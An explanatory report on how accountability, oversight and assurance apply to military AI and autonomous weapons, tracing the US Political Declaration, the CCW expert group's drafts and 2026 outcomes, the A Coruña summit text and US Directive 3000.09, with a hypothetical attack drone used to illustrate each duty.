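# Accountability, oversight and assurance for military AI: what each requires and how it can be tested

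## What accountability, oversight and assurance mean for military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from running payroll and scheduling repairs to analysing intelligence and choosing targets. When the software is part of a weapon, or helps an officer decide what to attack, a mistake can kill people whom the law protects. Governments speak of three duties when they discuss how to prevent such mistakes and what should follow them. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as intended within stated limits. Oversight is the ability and authority of people to understand, restrict, approve, correct or stop a system and its use. Accountability is the duty of identifiable people and states to explain a decision or outcome and bear the consequences.

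Officials often list accountability, oversight and assurance together without distinguishing them. In March 2024, however, states that had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI set up a separate working group for each. This gave each term an official use, though the boundaries the states drew are debatable.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that most states in the UN talks on these weapons accept roughly that wording but have not agreed on a formal definition. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the formal decision.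 Diplomats began discussing these systems seriously only in 2023, and reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine made the subject urgent.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support software differ in what the last human decision covers. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period, without knowing which objects the weapon will strike. An officer using decision-support software approves a particular target, but may know little about it beyond what the screen shows. That officer is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available information should lead one to reject it.

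Autonomy does not require AI, since a weapon can select targets by a simple sensor rule. AI can also be used for tasks such as sorting photographs, where the program doesn't control anything.

### The law of armed conflict in brief

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to both kinds of system. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

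Of these, only distinction looks like a recognition task that a machine could be scored on, and only partly, because a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target but wears the same uniform as one who is not. Proportionality depends on what a commander expects and on a weighing that has no agreed formula. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises governments' views on military AI. Some states suggested that AI could improve compliance with all three rules by giving forces a better picture of where civilians are. Others warned of indiscriminate force and of doubt about who is responsible for unlawful acts.

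Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, as Austria recalled in its reply to the UN Secretary-General. States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook's following edition, lists this principle among the points of consensus.

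### Three questions

Assurance means examining a machine to establish whether there is good reason to trust it within its limits. Engineers check that it meets its specification (verification) and that it suits its real use (validation). Testing and evaluation means running it under chosen conditions, measuring the results and judging whether it is fit for use. A commander can learn little from a recognition rate of 98 per cent unless the testers also state the operating limits within which it holds: the targets, terrain, weather, duration and enemy action. Engineers may set all this out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to its evidence and states the assumptions. Most of this work comes before deployment, but a software update or a change in the enemy's camouflage can invalidate the earlier evidence.

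Oversight concerns whether people can judge the system and stop it, so assessing it means examining the people and the machine together. A stop button provides oversight only if the person beside it has the information, time, training and authority to press it. People can also exercise oversight long before an attack, when senior officials approve a weapon for service or a commander decides where and for how long it may operate. Germany (2025) describes its approach as a "framework of human control", consisting of steps that set boundaries within which the algorithm may operate, together with an element of judgement. Governments disagree over how to describe human judgement and control, and their rival official wordings include "meaningful", "context-appropriate" and "appropriate levels".

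Accountability means that an institution, such as a chain of command, a ministry, a manufacturer or a state, must answer for the result. It answers afterwards, but this depends on records kept from the start. An audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct what the system did, what people saw and who decided. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which draws its cases from cyber operations, singles out records of who authorised deployment and who in the chain of command authorised the action. A legislature needs both to ask whether its own state acted proportionately and with proper authority. Lawyers and philosophers speak of an accountability gap when serious harm occurs and nobody can fairly or lawfully be made to answer for it.

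| | Assurance | Oversight | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there good reason to trust the system within its limits? | Can people judge it and stop it? | Who must answer for the result? |
| What one examines | The machine | People and machine working together | The institution |
| When | Mainly before use, and again after every relevant change | At approval, at launch and during use | Mainly after use, with roles and records settled beforehand |
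| Evidence | Test results, stated operating limits, assurance cases | Experiments with operators, exercises, approval procedures, observed decisions | Audit trails, orders, investigations, judgments |
| Typical failure | Conditions in the field differ from those in the tests | A person approves without the time, knowledge or power to refuse | Records are missing, or every participant points to another |

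Accountability, oversight and assurance are separate duties, but officials can be tempted to substitute one for another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports the criticism that a standard of "appropriate human judgment" can let vague assurances about a system's design obscure accountability, especially when a contractor gives them. The paper argues that the rival standard of "meaningful human control" does not solve the problem. Under either standard, a system's behaviour can drift after deployment, and an institution can press its staff not to challenge faulty outputs. The paper recommends pairing any form of oversight with rigorous tests of the system's actual behaviour.

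### A drone with one duty missing

To illustrate the separation, suppose an army buys a small attack drone whose camera and software recognise military vehicles. An officer draws a five-by-four-kilometre rectangle on a map, and for up to forty minutes the drone attacks any military vehicle it finds there. An operator watches the video and can call off an attack. The drone stores its images, its classifications and every command it receives. It is an autonomous weapon because it selects each vehicle itself after launch.

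If only assurance is missing, the operator still has good training and a working link, the officer has signed for the launch, and the records are complete. But the manufacturer tested the software only over dry, open ground in summer, and the army is flying the drone over farmland in snow. The drone turns towards a tractor with a long trailer, and the operator recognises it and aborts. Ten minutes later the drone picks out a dairy's lorry under a tarpaulin. The picture is as unclear to the operator as to the software; the operator lets the attack run, and the driver dies. Investigators know by the next day who launched the drone and who let the attack run. They also find that nobody had grounds to expect the software to work over snow, so the officer who had to estimate the danger to civilians before launch had no basis for doing so.

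In another version of the case, only oversight is missing. The army has tested the drone over snow, among farm vehicles and decoys, and knows how rarely it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Orders and records are in place. However, the staff fixes the rectangle the evening before, the officer at the launch site has no authority to alter it, and nobody can recall the drone in flight. In the morning, families fleeing a village stop to rest beside a parked armoured carrier. The drone identifies the carrier correctly and destroys it, and the blast kills the families. The software performed as expected from the tests. An officer with a view of the road might have judged the civilian harm excessive, but under this arrangement no officer could look and intervene. The commander who approved it will have to answer for that, but too late to prevent the deaths.

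Accountability can fail even when the drone is well tested and the operator is able to see, judge and stop an attack. For example, the drone might hit an ambulance because the software misread the vehicle, because the operator misread a clear picture, or because a superior ordered the operator to let the attack continue. Nobody can establish which if the unit has wiped the drone's memory for its next flight and two headquarters each say the other approved the mission. The victims' families then get no explanation, and the army cannot find out whether the software was at fault. If it was, the test results the army relies on for the next flight are wrong.

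All three failures would still be possible if the drone were replaced with a program that lists suspected military vehicles for an officer to approve one by one. Missing oversight would be harder to spot, because the record would show a human approval for every strike even if the officer had only a few seconds for each and no other source of information.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. Few states endorsed the first version, and the United States revised it that November. According to Palayer and Bruun, the revision dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control, which some governments had read as legitimizing nuclear weapons. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the text.

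It contains ten measures, lettered A to J. States should see that their armed forces adopt the principles (A), conduct legal reviews and take other steps to comply with international law (B), have senior officials supervise applications with high consequences (C), and take steps to minimise unintended bias (D). The personnel involved should exercise appropriate care (E), and defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation (F). Training should enable users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias (G). Systems should have explicit, well-defined uses (H), undergo rigorous testing and assurance throughout their lives (I), and have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (J).

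*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is the fullest commentary on the Declaration. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war. Their reading draws on inside knowledge but does not bind other endorsing states. They stress that the Declaration creates no legal obligations and that "military AI capabilities" covers far more than weapons, including decision support, finance and recruitment. Testing under measure I should be more rigorous where the consequences of failure are more serious.

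Some of their interpretations narrow the text. Measure C covers the development and deployment of a system but not its use. Measure F gives only a state's own defence personnel the means to audit a system, so a parliament or a foreign investigator could not rely on the measure.

### How ten measures became three working groups

On 19 and 20 March 2024, 161 representatives of 60 countries met at the University of Maryland or joined online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting. Forty-six of the countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, two US officials described how countries would divide the work. The United States and Bahrain would lead a group on assurance, which covered defined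 uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal would lead one on accountability, which covered training, auditable documentation and appropriate care. Austria, at first alone, would lead one on oversight, which covered legal review, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Palayer and Bruun give nearly the same account, but it is only partly independent, because they cite Breaking Defense for two of the groups and a recorded UN event for the group on accountability.

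The oversight group received measures B to D of the Declaration, the accountability group E to G and the assurance group H to J. No group received measure A, the general promise to adopt the principles. Each group got three consecutive measures, which suggests that the allocation largely followed the order of the text. The officials also said that the United States chose the technical measures because it thought it had most to contribute there.

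Several measures would fit as well, or better, under another heading. Measure J, on switching off a misbehaving system, is listed under assurance, but switching a system off is oversight if a person does it. The placement makes more sense for the example Steene and Jenks give, a space launcher that monitors itself and self-destructs faster than a human controller could react. Training against automation bias is listed under accountability, although it helps people judge a machine's advice, which is oversight. The three accountability measures all apply before anything has gone wrong. None of the ten measures expressly requires a state to investigate an incident, punish anyone or compensate victims. The closest is a suggestion in the commentary on measure B, which is listed under oversight, that states could set up channels for reporting violations of the law.

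Bias shows most clearly that the boundaries are conventions. To an engineer, unintended bias is a kind of error. If most of the pictures used to train the invented drone came from one region, it may mistake another region's farm vehicles for military ones more often. As part of assurance, a tester would measure the error rate in each region and ask for better data. The United Nations summary likewise lists bias among technological risks, alongside poor testing. Participants in UN discussions a year after the Maryland meeting took a similar view. *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), treats bias from unsuitable training data as a problem of technical reliability.

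The states still had reasons for their choice. Measure D descends from a US Defense Department principle called "Equitable", and Steene and Jenks illustrate it with software that screens personnel for promotion. An army may deliberately favour candidates with language skills, and senior officials, not testers, should decide which biases are intended. The drafters chose "minimize" because they thought complete elimination unattainable, although Breaking Defense described the group's task as "elimination". CISSM's record of the Maryland meeting includes concerns about both discrimination by gender, race or religion and biased data that could lead a system to misidentify noncombatants.

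Other governments have kept the three ideas together without dividing them this way. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the 2024 blueprint from the second summit on responsible military AI, lists testing protocols, national oversight mechanisms and accountability frameworks together.

### What the groups have done since

The public record for 2024 and 2025 shows no report, standard or set of guidelines published by any of the three groups. UN Web TV's notice for a UN side event in October 2024, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mentions exchanges between experts, shared best practices and help for states with less capacity, but no document. In 2025 Austria told the UN Secretary-General that it was co-chairing the group on oversight with Germany and "facilitating the sharing of best practices". Germany confirmed the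 co-chairmanship in its own reply in April of that year, but neither country described the practices.

The other groups are harder still to trace. In its views on the same UN resolution, Canada endorsed oversight, assurance and accountability but did not mention that it co-led the group on accountability. It also did not mention the Declaration in an October speech at the UN that dealt partly with military AI (Canada, 2025). The UN summary includes no reply from the United States, Bahrain or Portugal. The full membership was due to meet again in 2025, but Bruun and colleagues record no such meeting in their review of that year and mention the Declaration only in passing.

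The groups' silence is only weak evidence that they have been inactive. The officials who spoke to Breaking Defense presented closed-door talks as a strength of the process, and the groups may have produced guidance that only members have seen. But the endorsing states promised to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, and outsiders cannot test a system against unpublished guidance.

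The position of the leading state, the United States, has also changed. It did not oppose the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, but it voted against the second a year later, in December 2025. Two months after that vote, around a third of the countries at the next summit on military AI agreed to a declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

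## What international texts require

Governments have negotiated their most detailed wording on autonomous weapons in a UN expert group in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether a treaty or something weaker would follow. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describes its work in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that changed during the talks.

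The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is the group's draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. It has five numbered parts, which delegates call boxes. The consensus in it was provisional, because delegates treated nothing as settled until everything was. A draft like this is weaker evidence of what states accept than an adopted text, but it contains details that some states later refused, so it helps show where agreement ended.

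### Which weapons the text covers

Box I characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons integrated with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its use only damages objects. The group kept a characterization in its final report of September 2026, and the US delegation counted this among the main advances because the group had long been unable to agree on one.

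According to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated the group's understanding of the wording for the record hours before the adoption. A system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The characterization covers it if the people planning an attack specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to strike. The hypothetical drone that attacks any military vehicle inside a rectangle is therefore an autonomous weapon in the group's sense. It would apparently not be one if the officer had selected a particular column of vehicles and sent the drone to attack it.

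None of the clauses below applies to decision-support software either, because a person approves each target. A program that lists targets for an officer is therefore excluded, even if the officer has very little time to look at them.

### Box III: judgement, control and limits on use

Box III begins by prohibiting states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and from directing autonomous weapons at civilians. States also may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. These rules restate existing law, but the last one depends on assurance, which the officer who launched the drone over snow in the hypothetical example lacked.

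The box's central statement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Five measures follow, all introduced by "should".

Under the first, a responsible chain of command operates the weapon and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations. This supports oversight and prepares for accountability by establishing in advance who decides.

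The second and most concrete measure is that those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, among other things by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out on its own. These operating limits give a commander some control over a weapon that nobody will be steering. The officer who launched the invented drone had restricted it to a class of targets, a rectangle and forty minutes, but had not capped the number of attacks, so a software fault could have repeated itself until the ammunition or the time ran out. The measure contains no figures, so a state could set a limit of forty hours and still claim to have followed it.

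The third measure prevents the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A drone that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the testers examined and might no longer carry out the task the officer approved.

The fourth is that states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. As with the similar measure in the Political Declaration, stopping the weapon is oversight if a person does it and assurance if a timer does. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the clause with a timer alone. In the example of the families resting beside an armoured carrier, a timer set to forty minutes would not have saved them.

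The fifth measure keeps the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricts it to military objects.

The adjective "context-appropriate" has been disputed throughout. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether, by using it, they accepted that people can exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He also asked what factors should determine how much control is necessary and when. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions. Campaign groups prefer "meaningful". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the expert group in March, argues that accountability is possible only where human control is meaningful, and that users must understand how a system functions for their control to be meaningful.

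"Meaningful" implies a minimum level of human control that no circumstances can lower, whereas "context-appropriate" lets the level depend on the circumstances. The practical argument for the second is that a warship firing at incoming missiles on the open sea has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, so it makes little sense to demand the same attention to each shot there as over a village. The danger is that the state using the weapon also judges how much control the context requires. Neither term comes with a measure that an inspector could apply.

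### Box IV: legal review, testing and bias

Box IV covers the period before deployment and, where applicable, the rest of the weapon's life. States should conduct legal reviews, and should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. They should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, through training and through testing and evaluation that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also act against automation bias and unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

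Testing and measures against biased data are part of assurance, while training and measures against automation bias support oversight. A legal review serves both, because lawyers need test results to assess a weapon and senior officials can use that assessment to keep the weapon out of service.

The testing clause doesn't specify who should run the tests, how realistic a simulation must be or what result would disqualify a weapon. A manufacturer's own simulation over dry summer fields would arguably satisfy it.

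Stop Killer Robots (2026), which wanted all the measures in the box to become legal rules, asked for the opening phrase that sets them apart from states' legal obligations to be deleted. The campaign also pointed out that Additional Protocol I already requires legal review. That requirement applies only to parties to the Protocol, and Türkiye, among others, is not one.

### Box V: responsibility and investigation

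Box V restates the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines and applies it to a weapon's whole life. States "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of the law, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have involved violations of humanitarian law.

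The duty to investigate in Box V has no equivalent in the US-led Political Declaration, but it is narrow. The mechanisms are internal, so an army can investigate itself and publish nothing. They apply to possible violations, and an army could decide that an honest misidentification, such as the dairy lorry under its tarpaulin, was not one. No clause in the five boxes requires a state to keep records, so an army could wipe its drone's memory and then open the required investigation with nothing to examine.

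Box V also lists understandable interfaces, instructions and training as ways to promote accountability. These are in substance oversight measures, like the training measure in the Political Declaration. They affect accountability indirectly, because it is hard to blame an operator fairly for a decision if the screen did not show clearly enough what was happening.

| Clause in the December 2025 text | Force of the wording | Duty it mainly serves |
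|---|---|---|
| III.2: no use if the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibition | Assurance |
| III.7A: responsible chain of command, legal assessment by a human | Should | Oversight and accountability |
| III.7B: limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Should | Oversight and assurance |
| III.7C: no significant change to mission parameters by the system alone | Should | Assurance and oversight |
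| III.7D: deactivation or an automatic mechanism | Should | Oversight if a person acts, otherwise assurance |
| IV.1–2: legal review, including of significant modifications | Should | Assurance and oversight |
| IV.4A and IV.5: testing, measures against biased data | Should | Assurance |
| IV.4B, IV.6 and V.3: training, clear interfaces, measures against automation bias | Should | Oversight |
| V.2: individual accountability | Must | Accountability |
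| V.4–5: suppression of violations, investigation of incidents | Must | Accountability |

The firmest language largely restates obligations that many states already have. The operational and technical provisions, which would add most to existing law, use "should".

### What the September 2026 report kept and lost

UNODA (2026) lists three further drafts, dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, and then the final report. The group adopted the report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, described it as "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. Human Rights Watch says the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to design and development, or to ethical considerations, and that it narrows the focus from international law in general to humanitarian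 law.

The December text contains none of the four words, so the first of these losses is not a loss relative to that text. The words entered the draft in the first half of 2026. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described a paragraph of the July draft that required all four in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph because, together with the ban on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate, it turned the general prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into something states could apply.

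Several governments had doubts, and in a United Nations transcript of the talks, Singapore observed that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text demanded. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows that the paragraph was still in place a day before the talks ended. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not consider its terms agreed language in humanitarian law, but he had kept them, with clarifications, because many others valued them. When he presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, but he mentioned none of the four properties. His summary was brief, but it fits Human Rights Watch's account.

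The change affects assurance most directly. A tester can measure predictability and reliability by recording how much a weapon's behaviour varies under stated conditions and how often it does what it should. A poor weapon can more easily meet a requirement that its commander understand it, since a commander may understand that a drone mistakes one farm lorry in five for an army vehicle. The general prohibitions might still rule that drone out, but they give the tester no threshold, and neither did the four words on their own.

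A smaller edit may matter as much for oversight as the loss of explainability. The December text required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September the chair changed it to require only that such understanding be possible, because understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could then comply by buying a system with a good manual, even if the operators on duty had never read it.

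Removing traceability weakened accountability the most, because it was the closest the drafts came to requiring an audit trail. The chair had also cut back one of the last paragraphs so that it contained only "the essence that is needed" and did not interfere in states' internal matters. This was probably the clause on investigations, judging by its position and his description. France later listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects experts still had to work on.

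The references to design and development matter to all three duties because engineers decide early whether an operator will be able to abort an attack, what data the weapon will store and the conditions under which its software is trained. A rule that covers only use applies after those decisions are made, when the army must either accept the weapon or do without it. It also draws attention away from the officials and companies who made those decisions.

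Other cuts are easier to confirm, because the chair or the governments described them in the transcripts. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. France and the United States, which differ on how soon to negotiate a treaty, both told the preparatory meeting that the review of modified systems remained unresolved. France also said the text lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye had referred to a clause on that subject hours before the adoption, so either the clause was cut at the very end or too little of it survived to satisfy France.

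The report kept the human element but changed the wording. In September, the chair, the United States and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment". In the December phrase, "human" applied to both nouns, but in the September wording it clearly applies only to judgment, so a government could argue that the control may be technical. Italy described the adopted concept as covering control exercised "directly or indirectly", which answers the chair's 2025 question in favour of those who think a commander can exercise control before launch. Governments disagree about how much practical detail remains. The US delegation praised the paragraphs explaining the two concepts, while Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying them.

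### Is existing law enough?

Nobody in the group disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States conclude from this that new binding rules are unnecessary, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. They can cite the draft itself, since Box II affirms that the law governs past, present and future weapons regardless of technology, and most of the prohibitions in Box III would bind a state even if they were not restated. For example, a commander who launches a weapon without being able to limit its effects already breaks the law.

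At the preparatory meeting, Russia also said it expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. If it is right, a ban on a whole category could forbid the weapon that would spare the most civilians in a given attack. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The US delegation proposed first having subgroups of legal and technical experts clarify how existing rules apply, and having states voluntarily share information about their practice, since the technology and the practice are changing quickly. India, which also favoured further deliberation, warned against hindering legitimate research and asked for recognition that states face different security conditions.

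The case for binding rules starts from the fact that states can interpret general principles differently. Austria told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. For example, every state might affirm that an attacker must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, while one allows its drones to search for forty minutes and another allows a week.

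The ICRC also argues that an autonomous weapon may fail to detect that a target has stopped being lawful after launch. A tank or a military radar is a lawful target by its nature and is likely to remain one until the strike, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. People can change status even faster, for example by surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. It therefore proposed adding to the draft a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also expects that weapons that target people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

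ICRC (2026) proposes legal limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale for the remaining weapons, much like those that Box III only recommends. The paper cites the treaties against chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that such bans can work. In response to the claim that new weapons will be more humane, it notes that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair reply to general optimism about technology, but it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. Russia, however, offered the meeting no evidence that autonomous weapons reduce harm.

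The two sides differ mainly over who should turn general principles into specific limits, and when. The state conducting an attack is best placed to judge it if each attack needs its own judgement, but if some uses go wrong predictably, a common rule made beforehand protects people whom a later investigation could not help. The US delegation's list of open questions, which includes how existing rules apply to these weapons, supports Austria's premise that the law is unclear. Guidelines could also answer those questions, so the list does not settle whether the answers have to be binding.

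China's position is less clear. In a statement of a few sentences to the preparatory meeting, it said that "China supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and that it hoped consensus-based negotiations would yield a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. This commits China to the forum and to further rules of some kind, but leaves open whether it would accept binding ones.

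The number of states that support a treaty depends on what they are asked to support. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its parties. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October to call for negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. But the resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, so a state could vote yes and still prefer guidelines.

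### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the responsible committee, had proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

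Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened. He publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told one another in the corridors, but his account of the successive texts is specific. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". During the last night, the proposed protocol was changed to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

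The outcome, according to Jurist, is a mandate for the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is complete. The experts could still write the same clauses as they could under the mandate that Austria and its partners wanted. But no government has committed to a binding result, and any of them can block one at the end.

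Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling it a "significant achievement" but conceding that one could also see the glass as half empty. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a higher count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

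### The A Coruña text

Outside the UN, governments have met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Hague summit of 2023 produced a *Call to Action*, the Seoul summit of 2024 a *Blueprint for Action* and the A Coruña summit of February 2026 *Pathways to Action*. All three texts are voluntary. *Pathways to Action* is the most practical and is meant for companies, universities and civil society as well as states. Unlike the Geneva text, it covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also makes the degree of human involvement depend on factors such as training and fatigue.

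Its point on testing is more demanding than Box IV. Testers should match their requirements to the expected benefits and risks, certify systems where appropriate, and limit each one to the defined uses for which they have tested and validated it. If a drone were approved for open desert, an army following this advice would need new evidence before flying it over snowy farmland. Another point is that participants should develop the field of AI assurance, and that rapid advances in capability may outpace its methods.

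The text includes accountability measures that the Geneva drafts lacked. Participants should keep audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, and have mechanisms for reporting incidents, to strengthen "traceability, explainability and oversight". They should also consider digital forensics and clear procedures for after-action reviews. States and individuals remain accountable for omissions as well as actions, so an official who skipped a test would be as accountable as one who ordered a strike. States should also avoid "accountability gaps", a term the text does not define.

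Dawn reports that only 35 of the 85 states present signed, whereas around 60, including the United States but not China, had endorsed the earlier summit texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several attendees also cited uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their rivals do not. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government objects to audit trails or testing.

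Part of the difference between the Geneva and A Coruña texts comes from the rules of each forum. At a summit, willing states can sign a detailed text without the agreement of the others. Under the Convention, any of the 128 states can have a word removed, and Russia, the United States, China and India have all accepted the text that remains.

### Agreement on words and evidence of practice

Because every party to the Convention accepted the sentence, none can easily maintain after September 2026 that human judgment is irrelevant to the lawful use of autonomous weapons. But states still disagree about what the sentence requires. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye put on record that "must" in the report only reflects obligations a state already has, that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, and that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control.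 Austria wanted the same text to become the basis of a treaty.

These documents do not show what armed forces do. A government can endorse realistic testing without doing it, and one that refuses to sign may still test thoroughly. Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflicts. Only records from the forces involved could show whether those drones had limits on area and duration, and whether anyone had reviewed them. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal review, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and Türkiye insisted that the report does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. India and the United States want the next round of talks to include voluntary exchanges about how states apply the rules. These could produce some evidence of practice in 2027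 and 2028, although each government would choose what to disclose.

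## What national rules require

The Geneva and A Coruña texts leave each state to decide how long a weapon may search for targets, how realistic its tests must be and who may keep it out of service. The United States has published one of the most detailed sets of rules on these questions. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they must verify first. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

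### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva text does, and a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The hypothetical drone that attacks any military vehicle in a rectangle would therefore count as autonomous and need senior approval.

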